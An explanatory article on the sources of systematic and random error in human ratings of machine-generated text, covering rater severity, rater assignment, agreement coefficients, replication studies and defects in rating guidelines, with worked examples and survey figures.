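# Why human ratings of generated text are systematically inconsistent: guidelines, task difficulty, raters, sample size and rating scales

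## Human ratings of generated text and the two kinds of error in them

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what a machine has written, such as a translation, a summary or a chat reply. Researchers use the ratings mainly to compare systems, meaning the models or methods that produced the text. They also use them to develop automatic metrics, which are programs that score text without a person and cost less than human evaluation. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023) points out that researchers check these metrics against human ratings as if the ratings were the truth, and train some of the metrics on them.

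Human ratings of generated text are less reliable than their use implies. Two people who read the same summary under the same instructions often score it differently, and one person may score it differently on a second reading. Part of this inconsistency is noise, and the rest comes from the study's design and recurs when the study is repeated with the same design.

### How a rating study works

A study starts with a choice of items. Each item is one piece of generated text together with its input, such as a system's summary and the news story it summarizes. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 conference papers from 2018. Among the papers that reported the number of items, the median was 100 and the range was 2 to 5,400.

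Next the researchers pick a criterion, the quality to be rated (fluency, factual accuracy, coverage), and write a guideline, the instructions that define the criterion and how to judge it. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the guideline from an OpenAI study that rated news summaries on seven-point scales. For coverage, a summary earned 7 if it contained all the important information, 4 if it lacked at least one piece that a reader needs to understand the situation, and 1 if it contained nothing relevant. For accuracy, any unsupported statement, however small, capped the score at 5. Many studies give raters less guidance. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey of 478 evaluation questions, which found that the researchers who used them had left the criterion undefined for 279.

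Among the 55% of the 2018 papers that reported the number of raters, the median was four. Some researchers hire a few experts, while others recruit dozens of ordinary readers, often through crowdsourcing sites, where people do small tasks for pay. Each rater reads items and scores them, most often on a five-point scale.

The organiser of an evaluation must also decide which raters score which items. In 83% of the 2018 papers that reported the figures, every rater saw every item, but this is rarely feasible in large studies. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents an evaluation platform of the same name that offers three ways to assign items. The organiser can fix each rater's items in advance, which is the most common practice. The software can instead draw the next item at random from those not yet scored, or it can steer raters towards the systems doing best so far.

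Finally, the researchers average each system's scores and rank the systems by their averages. Only a third of the 2018 papers added a statistical test. Many researchers skip human evaluation entirely. Zouhar and Kocmi found none in 55 of 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### What a single score contains

Take one rater's score for one item. A simple model splits it into four parts:

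score = true quality − rater severity + rater-by-item effect + random remainder

In symbols, for item *i* and rater *r*:

y(i,r) = q(i) − s(r) + g(i,r) + e(i,r)

The study is meant to estimate an item's true quality, q. Since nobody can observe q, it needs a workable definition, such as the average score that an unlimited pool of suitable raters would give the item under the guideline.

Rater severity, s, is a rater's stable tendency to score lower than other raters. A rater with a severity of 0.5 takes half a point off every score, and a lenient rater has a negative severity. Because q is the pool's average, severities across the pool average to zero.

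The rater-by-item effect, g, is a rater's stable tendency to score particular items higher or lower than their overall severity predicts. For example, a translator who dislikes informal phrasing in legal texts will give low scores to legal texts that contain it and score other items normally. The term also includes habits that a single severity figure cannot express. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe raters who keep to the middle of the scale. These raters score excellent items too low and bad items too high.

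The random remainder, e, is the part of a rating that changes when the same rater scores the same item again, for example because their attention lapsed or they were undecided between 3 and 4. It can be large. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval.

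Suppose a summary deserves a 5. A rater with a severity of 1 (−1), who also dislikes bullet points (−0.5 on this item) and happens to score a little higher on this occasion (+0.5), gives it a 4.

Systematic error has a stable direction under given conditions, so repeating the study under those conditions does not average it out. Random error has no stable direction, and averaging *n* independent judgements divides its typical size by the square root of *n*. The remainder e is random error by definition, but severity and the rater-by-item effect can become either kind.

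The model has no separate term for a bias that all raters in the pool share. Because q is the pool's average, it includes that bias. Elangovan and colleagues describe a likely example, people's tendency to mistake fluent text for true text. Adding raters from the same pool will not reveal this bias, but checking each claim against its source might. The average may also match nobody's view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Neither user is wrong, and the researcher chooses to treat their difference as error by averaging their ratings.

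### When a rater's severity averages out

A harsh rater stays harsh however many items they score, so severity is a systematic error for that rater. Across a pool of raters, severity varies at random. Whether it acts as systematic or random error in a study's results depends on the design.

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, each with a true quality of 3.5. Two raters do the work. One scores everything 0.5 high and so gives 4.0 on average, and the other scores everything 0.5 low and gives 3.0. The lenient rater does 80% of A's items and 20% of B's. The harsh rater does the remainder. Then:

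- A's average is 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.8
- B's average is 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.2

System A scores 0.6 points higher than system B only because of differences between their raters. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about ±0.28 with 100 items per system and about ±0.03 with 10,000. Rating more items reduces this margin but leaves the gap at 0.6, which makes the false conclusion that A is better look more certain.

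The general rule is short. If rater *r* does a share p(A,r) of A's items and p(B,r) of B's, then, leaving rater-by-item effects aside, the gap between the two averages settles at

q(A) − q(B) − Σ s(r) × [p(A,r) − p(B,r)]

where the sum runs over the raters. The number of items appears nowhere in it. The unwanted term vanishes when each rater does the same share of A's items as of B's. An even split achieves this, and both systems then average 3.5. A lopsided workload can achieve it too: if the lenient rater does 80% of both systems' items, both average 3.8 and the gap is zero, although each score is 0.3 too high. A design can be fine for ranking systems and still mislead about how good any of them is.

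Choosing the rater at random for each item turns differences in rater severity into random error. On average, each rater scores the same share of every system's items, but the shares differ a little in any one study. With these two raters, chance imbalance would typically shift the gap between systems by about 0.22 at 10 items per system and by 0.07 at 100. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that with their random-draw option, a pessimistic rater can happen to see one model more often.

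Giving each system its own panel of raters is riskier, because the error then depends mostly on the number of raters rather than the number of items. If the severities of raters in the pool have a standard deviation of 0.5, panels of two typically misestimate the gap between systems by 0.5. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take panels of 50.

The organisers of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, put the same proportion of each system's translations into every rater's batch so that an overly harsh or lenient rater would affect all systems equally. Knowles describes this design in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (2021) and explains why researchers cannot simply estimate each rater's severity from their average score and subtract it. If two raters scored entirely different items, the one with the higher average may be more lenient or may have had better translations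 to score. To tell which, researchers need some shared basis for comparison, such as items that both raters have scored.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used real ratings to test how much the assignment of raters matters. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, with three raters on every document. Some raters were clearly harsher than others on the same material, and the researchers suspect that some marked errors as major that others marked as minor. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings under different assignment rules. They measured stability as the chance that a repeat of a study would agree with the original on the direction of every significant difference between systems.

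Without a rule for assigning outputs to raters, a lenient rater could end up with most of one system's output. Giving each rater an equal number of outputs from every system removes that risk, and it improved stability considerably. Giving one rater all the systems' outputs for the same document generally did better still, and for English-German it roughly doubled stability compared with no rule. This may be because, in the model above, part of a rater-by-item effect comes from the input. For example, a rater may be strict about legal texts regardless of who translated them. If the same rater scores every system's version of a legal text, that strictness lowers all the scores and cancels out when the systems are compared, although a dislike of one system's style does not. Riley and colleagues worked with experienced professionals and caution that their advice may apply less well to non-experts.

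### Five design flaws

Assignment settles what happens to raters' habits once they exist. As to where the inconsistency comes from, Elangovan and colleagues hold that the non-random part arises mainly from five design flaws:

1. ill-defined guidelines
2. highly complex tasks
3. evaluators who lack the right qualifications or do not suit the task
4. too few evaluators or too small a set of test items
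5. rating scales such as the Likert scale, on which people pick one of several graded options

Most of these factors fit the model fairly well. When a guideline omits boundary cases, each rater has to invent a rule and then applies it to every item of that type, which produces a rater-by-item effect. Complex tasks, such as judging in one go how complete a long summary is, encourage shortcuts, and raters who take the same shortcut make the same mistake. Crowdworkers rating specialised material may miss errors that an expert would catch. If nearly all of them miss the same errors, the whole pool is biased, and averaging the ratings does not remove the bias.

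The last two causes, sample size and rating scales, fit the description "systematic" less well. A small group has too few raters for their differences in severity to cancel out, but it doesn't create those differences. Whether a small sample counts as a systematic flaw therefore depends on what a repeat of the study would hold fixed. Much of Elangovan and colleagues' criticism of rating scales concerns people who change their own scores from one occasion to the next, which is random error under the definitions above.

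*ConSiDERS* is a position paper that supports each flaw with earlier studies, some of them from outside language generation. Its list is a good way to organise the evidence, but the paper reports no experiment testing whether these five causes account for most of the inconsistency or how much each contributes. The list also omits uneven assignment of raters to systems, which can make one of two equally good systems appear better.

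### What the errors do to rankings and to training

Adjusting for differences between raters can change how models rank. In the OpenAI summarisation data, 15 raters scored summaries from 17 model variants, along with human-written summaries and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. T5 had the highest raw average score of the trained models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity and use of the scale. In the adjusted ranking, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had been scored by severe raters. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and many summaries had only one rater, so the new ranking is less reliable than the finding that rankings depend on who did the scoring.

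Developers also use human judgements to train the systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to write text that the reward model scores highly. Having raters choose between two outputs mostly removes the effect of severity, since a harsh rater is harsh on both, but it doesn't remove a rater's preference for certain kinds of text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two such preferences among the common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful to raters, and raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. It also lists instructions, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that shift people's judgements.

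Random and consistent errors in ratings affect training differently. Neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling with only a moderate loss in performance. Consistent bias is a more serious problem, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). If raters working under the same conditions keep favouring the same phrases, the reward model is likely to learn to reward those phrases. Training against that reward model can then make them more common in the system's output.

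## What agreement scores and repeated studies show

Random and consistent errors distort results in different ways, so researchers need to know which kind their ratings contain. Most researchers who check use inter-rater agreement, which measures how closely different raters' judgements of the same items match. A few have repeated whole studies with new raters.

Many papers don't even report agreement between raters. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) looked at 135 papers with human evaluations from specialist language-generation conferences between 2008 and 2018, and only 24 (18%) gave an agreement figure. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) looked at 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on longer generated texts, and 46% gave one.

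### How the measures work

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It makes raters look more consistent than they are, because some matches happen by luck. Two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins will agree on about half the items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa suits two raters who sort items into categories, such as "supported" and "unsupported". Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa counts near misses on a graded scale as partial agreement.

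Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. De is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by comparing ratings across the whole study regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With categories, any mismatch counts as 1. With numerical scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and a 1 and a 5 count as 16. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if not every rater scores every item.

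The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. One common version is:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance is the variation in severity. Some versions leave it out, so that a harsh rater does not lower the result.

The same ratings can produce very different agreement scores depending on the measure. Suppose a lenient rater gives four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsh rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give a summary the same score, so percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.23. Alpha with squared differences is 0.71, because their scores are always only one point apart. The ICC is 0.77 with rater variance included and 1 without it.

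James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, advises researchers to choose by the type of data, the number of raters and whether any ratings are missing:

| Measure | Data it suits | Raters | Allows missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | categories | compared in pairs | no |
| Cohen's kappa | categories | two | no |
| Fleiss' kappa | categories | three or more, the same number per item | no |
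| Weighted kappa | ordered grades | two | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | categories, grades or numbers | two or more | yes |
| ICC | numbers | two or more | yes |

The ICC requires a further choice between measuring the reliability of one rater's score and that of an average over several raters. James also recommends giving a confidence interval, describing which raters scored what, and examining where they disagreed. In the survey by Amidei and colleagues, nine of the 24 papers that reported agreement used a coefficient that did not suit the data.

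### How 90% agreement can give a kappa of 0.80 or 0.44

Kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on how often raters agree. In both of these studies, two raters answer yes or no about 100 items and agree on 90:

| Study | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 |

In the balanced study, each rater says yes to half the items. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In the lopsided study, each rater says yes to 90% of the items. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

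Krippendorff's alpha falls in the same way. For two raters with complete categorical data, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha includes a small-sample correction. In the lopsided study, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. James describes the two as equivalent in this case, which is only approximately true.

Researchers call this drop the kappa paradox, and some prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. In the lopsided study, AC1 is 0.88. Whether AC1 is the better measure depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose "no" means that a summary contains a factual error. Each rater then flags ten summaries, but only five of them are the same. When one rater reports an error, the other agrees half the time, compared with 90% in the balanced study. For anyone trying to find errors, the low kappa therefore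 reflects a real problem that is hidden by the high AC1. Researchers who publish the four counts let readers check this.

### What agreement cannot show

Agreement coefficients measure how closely raters match one another, not how closely they match the truth. Suppose 40 of 100 summaries contain a factual error, and half of these errors are obvious while the other half are hidden in fluent prose. Two raters who catch all the obvious errors and none of the hidden ones agree on all 100 summaries and have a kappa of 1, but both report an error rate of 20% when the real rate is 40%.

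Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Correlation* that random errors lower agreement, but agreement measures were never meant to detect consistent errors.

High agreement can therefore result from problems in the evaluation. James mentions oversimplified guidelines, tight deadlines that push raters into superficial judgements, and groups of experts who share the same blind spots. Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding ratings. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes an experiment with four raters per item, in which the researchers discarded any score more than one median absolute deviation (a measure of spread) from the item's median. The standard cut-off is three deviations. Under the stricter rule, an item scored 1, 1, 2 and 0 keeps only the two 1s, so its raters appear to agree perfectly. Discarding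 scores this way made the published alpha far higher.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Here are three pairs of raters who judge whether each of 100 texts is fluent:

| Cause of disagreement | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is harsher | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Both guess on 40 hard items | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 |
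| A judges grammar, B judges ease of reading | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 |

More raters would help with guessing, a clearer guideline would help the pair who read "fluent" differently, and severity may need no remedy if both raters judge the same share of every system's output. But all three pairs have the same kappa, so a researcher has to look at the individual ratings to tell them apart. When one rater is harsher, that rater gives the lower rating in every disagreement. Guessing and different readings produce identical counts, but having both pairs rate the same items again would help to separate them. The guessers would disagree about a partly different set of texts, while the other pair would disagree about the same 20.

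Two raters may also disagree without either having made a mistake. Mei and colleagues warn that a single agreement coefficient mixes real differences of opinion with faults such as unclear instructions.

### Thresholds and the case for correlation

Krippendorff suggested discarding data with an alpha below 0.67, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and relying on data above that. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide to using alpha, presents similar figures as a common rule of thumb. Most evaluations of generated text would fall below 0.67. In the survey by Amidei and colleagues, the average was 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa.

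The cut-offs are partly arbitrary. Another popular scale, from Landis and Koch, labels values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", so it would accept an alpha of 0.62 that Krippendorff's scale treats as grounds for discarding the data. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which presents a software package for computing alpha, uses similar bands but suggests that the right threshold may depend on context. The mix of labels also affects alpha. The lopsided study above falls below Krippendorff's cut-off, while the balanced one reaches 0.80 with the same percent agreement. A coefficient from 100 items is also not very precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73 for the lopsided study and from about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced one.

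Amidei and colleagues object to agreement thresholds on more basic grounds. Thresholds make sense when a task has a correct answer that any trained person should reach, but they argue that two people can hold different and equally valid opinions of a text's fluency or usefulness. In their pilot study, seven people rated ten questions about passages of text from an existing dataset, and some disagreement persisted however often the researchers revised the guideline. They think it matters more whether one person's scores predict another's. By that standard, a strict rater and a generous one can both be reliable. They therefore want researchers to report a correlation coefficient alongside the agreement coefficient.

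Their best example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions, which three experts scored from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, low enough to discard the data under Krippendorff's rule. The correlation, measured by Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98. Gamma compares the number of item pairs that two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and ignores ties. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

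Krippendorff had already rejected correlation as a measure of reliability. He argued that correlation measures whether two raters' scores have a linear relationship, while reliability requires the scores to be the same. If they differ, another group of raters using the same guideline may not reproduce them.

The contrast between 0.52 and 0.98 also comes partly from the choice of coefficients. Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 3 and 4 as complete disagreement, and gamma, as Amidei and colleagues acknowledge, tends to run higher than other correlations. For the pair above in which B is harsher, gamma is 1.00 and the Pearson correlation is 0.65. For the other two pairs, gamma is 0.88 and Pearson's is 0.60.

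Correlation matters more than agreement for ranking systems when every rater scores the same share of each system's items, because differences in rater severity then cancel out. If the shares differ, or if the aim is an absolute number such as the percentage of summaries with errors, severity can distort the results even when correlation is high. Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, which covers both uses. Neither figure reveals shared bias, because raters who miss the same errors have perfect agreement and perfect correlation.

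Researchers can also compare two runs of the same study instead of relying on fixed thresholds. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) defines a coefficient for this called cross-kappa, which applies the formula for alpha to pairs of ratings of the same item, one from each run. A value of 0 means the two groups of raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means everyone in one group agrees with everyone in the other. If raters agree well within each run but poorly across the two, the groups differ in some consistent way that agreement within a single run cannot reveal.

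### How many studies can anyone repeat?

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) call an experiment repeatable if someone else could run it again with the same design, and reproducible if running it again gives the same results or supports the same conclusions. They estimate that just 5% of human evaluations in language processing are repeatable from public information. This estimate reflects missing details and practical barriers, and doesn't measure how many results would hold if the experiments were repeated.

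They searched papers from 2018 to 2022 in a leading conference and a leading journal. They excluded experiments that would have cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, ran over a long period or needed specialists such as doctors. Of the 116 papers left, about 5% gave enough detail for a repeat. Emailing authors, up to three times before trying a co-author, raised the share to a little under 20%. Of 20 randomly chosen papers, one had the necessary materials, again 5%. Those 20 papers described 26 experiments. The criterion was clear in all 26, but the number of raters was clear in only 14, and in only three was it clear whether the raters had received detailed instructions.

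Belz and colleagues also gathered results from the few repeat studies that existed by then. No repeat ranked the systems in the same order as the original on every criterion, although the rankings matched on three individual criteria.

### How often results held

ReproHum, a project with 20 partner laboratories, set out to collect better evidence. It planned more than 50 coordinated reproductions, according to the *ReproHum* page of CiTIUS, a Spanish research centre that took part. Each experiment covers one criterion on one dataset, and the plan was for two laboratories to repeat it separately. Both work from the same information and do not discuss the work with each other. Many of the results appeared through ReproNLP, an annual exercise in which laboratories repeat published evaluations.

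The organisers check how close the scores are across runs and whether the systems come out in the same order. They measure closeness with a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of a system's score across runs as a percentage of its mean, adjusted for the small number of runs. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) treats values up to about 10 as good, values between about 10 and about 30 as medium, and higher values as poor. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 repeated criteria from 2023 to 2025. With cut-offs at exactly 10 and 30, eight were good, 13 medium and five poor.

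The 2024 and 2025 reports together cover system rankings from 22 reproductions by ReproHum partners. In 11 of them, every pairwise comparison between systems came out as in the original study. Across all 22, 116 of 154 comparisons (about three quarters) matched the original. Ordering the systems at random would have preserved about half.

The results varied widely, as six of the experiments show:

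| What raters judged | Variation in scores | Comparisons that held |
|---|---|---|
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 4 | 6 of 6, and 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 27 | 3 of 3, and 3 of 3 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 28 | 3 of 3, and 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 56 | 12 of 21, and 18 of 21 |
| Factual truth of scientific definitions | 59 | 1 of 3 |
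| Number of repetitions in text written from data | 150 | 11 of 15 |

(Experiments with one figure in the last column had one repeat, so their variation covers two runs and does not compare exactly with the variation over three.)

Repeated studies often produced different scores but the same ranking of systems. In a study of scientific definitions, the best system's fluency score averaged 3.71 out of 4 originally and 3.12 and 3.02 in the two repeats. The new raters scored every system lower but ranked them in the same order, as harsher raters would. Scores can also differ between repeats. In a study of questions and answers for children's stories, one system's readability score was 4.71 out of 5 originally, 4.52 in one repeat and 3.85 in the other, yet both repeats preserved the whole ranking.

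The coefficient of variation exaggerates some failures because even a small change from a number near zero is large in percentage terms. The 150 in the table comes partly from systems for which the original study counted zero or one repetitions and the repeat study counted about ten.

Belz and colleagues found that scores tended to be closer when a study had more raters, fewer response options and a simpler judgement. The average variation was 16 in studies that asked raters to compare outputs and 23 in studies that asked them to score outputs directly. Because there were only 26 criteria and several of these features often occurred in the same study, the results cannot show which feature made the difference.

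### What a failed repeat can diagnose

When a repeat fails, the result depended on something that changed between the two runs, but finding out what changed is harder. Sometimes the two systems were just nearly equal. In one comparison of summarisation systems, the average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original study, where lower is better. They were 1.27 and 1.33 in one repeat and 1.49 and 1.46 in the other, which reversed the order by a difference of only 0.03.

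The raters are another possible cause. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation in which people compared the fluency of two text continuations or called a tie. Their participants called fewer ties. In one of the comparisons, the rate was 23%, down from 40% in the original study. Dinkar and colleagues had limited information about the original and no access to its pool of participants, so they could not tell whether the people or the procedure had changed. A second laboratory's results correlated at 0.75 with theirs and at only 0.07 with the original's. This makes a chance failure less likely but doesn't show what was different about the original.

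When repeat studies contradict each other, it is unclear what to conclude from them. For the fact-checking explanations in the table, one laboratory confirmed the whole ranking and the other confirmed only one of three comparisons. Neither laboratory could reproduce the published scores from the original raw data, so those scores were also in doubt.

In 2025 the organisers tried to settle such conflicts by giving the same task to large language models. When judging whether scientific definitions were factually true, the original raters had found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' outputs, and the new raters found them in 57%, 51% and 54%. The models found them in 25%, 35% and 85%. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original results are probably closer to the truth, and add that the new raters may have been an unusual sample. Each study had only two raters. However, Elangovan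 and colleagues point out in *Beyond Correlation* that models' errors tend to be systematic. The models could therefore share a bias with one pair of raters, which makes them weak evidence for which pair was right.

A failed repeat can also expose a mistake in the original study. Thomson and colleagues found flaws in all six of the experiments that ReproHum selected for its first phase. In one, a program that recorded factual errors kept only the last error in each sentence. Elsewhere, published numbers did not match the data.

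When a repeated study gets the same result, that result is less likely to be due to chance or to the particular people who did the rating. The repeat gives much less assurance against bias that both groups of raters share, or faults in materials that both studies use. For example, one script that Thomson and colleagues examined would have shown raters the second system's output twice and never shown them the third system's. The researchers who published the script said they introduced the mistake after their experiment, while documenting the code. Two laboratories that ran the published script unchanged could have agreed closely on the quality of the third system even though no rater had seen its output.

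## How unclear guidelines lead raters to judge different things

A laboratory that repeats a study normally reuses the original guideline, along with any gaps in it. The new raters then have to fill those gaps with rules of their own, as the original raters did.

Suppose a guideline asks raters to mark any summary that contains a factual error. A system summarizes a news story about a chief executive's resignation and adds that she had run the company since 2015, which is true but isn't in the story. Rater 1 checks each statement against the story and marks the summary, while Rater 2 checks whether each statement is true and passes it. Neither rater was careless, and each would probably make the same judgment again a week later.

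Suppose these two raters judge 100 summaries from each of two systems. Five of system A's summaries contain a false statement that contradicts the story, and another 20 contain a true addition like the one above. Fifteen of system B's summaries contain a false statement of this kind, and none contains a true addition.

| Rater | A's error rate | B's error rate | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (checks against the story) | 25% | 15% | B |
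| Rater 2 (checks whether it is true) | 5% | 15% | A |
| Average of the two | 15% | 15% | tie |

The two raters agree on 180 of the 200 summaries, with a kappa of 0.62, but still pick different systems as the best. Both rated every summary, which cancels out differences in overall severity but not a rater-by-item effect, where a rater is harsher on only some items. Here, Rater 1 is harsher on only one kind of summary, and only one system writes that kind.

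In a larger panel, if a share *p* of the raters check against the story, A's error rate approaches 5% + 20% × *p*, and A has the lower error rate only if *p* is below one half. More summaries make the estimate more precise, and more raters bring *p* closer to its value in the whole pool, but neither shows which kind of error the researchers meant to count. The researchers could specify this with one sentence in the guideline, as OpenAI did with its rule on unsupported statements.

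### One name, several criteria

Real studies have the same problem with "hallucination", which some researchers use to mean unsupported statements in a model's output and others use to mean false ones. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the text with its source. Seven papers used outside knowledge, and for 11 the reviewers could not work out the standard.

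Five of the 64 evaluations had no definition, 18 had no guideline, and only six included examples. Some of the definitions would not have helped much. One study told raters to give a 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this". Another study, on clinical text, counted missing information as well as incorrect information, although omitting information is a different error from inventing it.

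*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) found more than 200 terms for the qualities that raters judged in 165 papers. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) points out that two studies may use different names for the same quality or the same name for different ones. For instance, fluency, grammaticality and naturalness overlap. "Fluency" scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

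A single criterion can also combine several qualities. In a rating table from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), raters score explanations of a model's predictions for "non-redundancy", which covers repetition, irrelevance, common sense and material absent from the input. An explanation that contains no repetition or invented material but contradicts common sense fits the descriptions of both a very bad score (1 to 3) and a good one (5 to 7), so each rater has to decide which part of the criterion counts for more.

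### How many guidelines have gaps

Most researchers don't publish their guidelines, so readers can't check them. *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (Ruan, Wang and Wan, 2024) used a keyword search on 3,233 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022, and found 677 with human evaluation. Of these, 202 (29.84%) released a guideline for judging generated text. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the 677 appear to include papers on other language tasks.

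Later papers have not done much better. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers had released the guideline for 34.1% of the tasks. That figure includes labelling done to build datasets, and dataset papers documented their methods more fully than papers that evaluate models.

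Ruan and colleagues gathered 227 guidelines from the 202 papers they reviewed. Two trained students checked each guideline for defects, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one defect in 175 guidelines (77.09%). For comparison, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an early chat model, write another 239 guidelines, and 57% of those had defects.

Ruan and colleagues sorted the defects into eight types, and one guideline could have several:

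| Defect | What is wrong | Published guidelines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous definition | Raters can understand the task in more than one way | 85 (48.6%) |
| Unclear rating | There is no standard for a criterion or for the points on the scale | 70 (40.0%) |
| Prior knowledge | Raters need to know a subject or tool that the guideline does not explain | 49 (28.0%) |
| Edge cases | There is no instruction for awkward cases, such as two equally good summaries | 42 (24.0%) |
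| Ethical issues | The instructions overlook matters such as privacy | 20 (11.4%) |
| Unconscious bias | The instructions favour some results, for example by revealing which summary a person wrote | 13 (7.4%) |
| Others | Anything else | 7 (4.0%) |
| Inflexible instructions | The procedure is needlessly complex or rigid | 5 (2.9%) |

The percentages here are shares of the 175 defective guidelines. Ruan and colleagues label them as shares of all 227 guidelines, but they only give whole numbers of guidelines when calculated from 175. Of all 227, about 37% had an ambiguous definition and 31% had an unclear rating.

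These defects would affect scores in different ways. Ambiguous definitions, unclear ratings and unaddressed edge cases leave raters to invent their own rules. Unconscious bias in the guidelines skews all raters' scores in the same direction, so it can distort the result without lowering agreement. A privacy lapse may not affect the scores at all.

Ruan and colleagues counted defects in guidelines but did not collect ratings under them, so their 77% is not the share of studies with wrong results. An ambiguous phrase does no harm if every rater reads it as the researchers intended, or if the ambiguous case never comes up. Measuring the harm requires collecting ratings of the same texts under different versions of a guideline.

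### What changing the guideline does to ratings

The clearest experiment of this kind used social media posts instead of generated text. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Two groups decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with a detailed guideline and the other with only a short definition. The third group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful.

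| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed guideline | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Request for a personal view | 74% | 0.20 |

Raters given the short definition agreed no more than those given no definition. The posts that divided the short-definition group also did not differ systematically from those that divided the people giving personal views. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own opinions, as the private-rule account predicts. The high agreement under the detailed guideline shows that people can apply a shared rule, but not that the rule was a good one.

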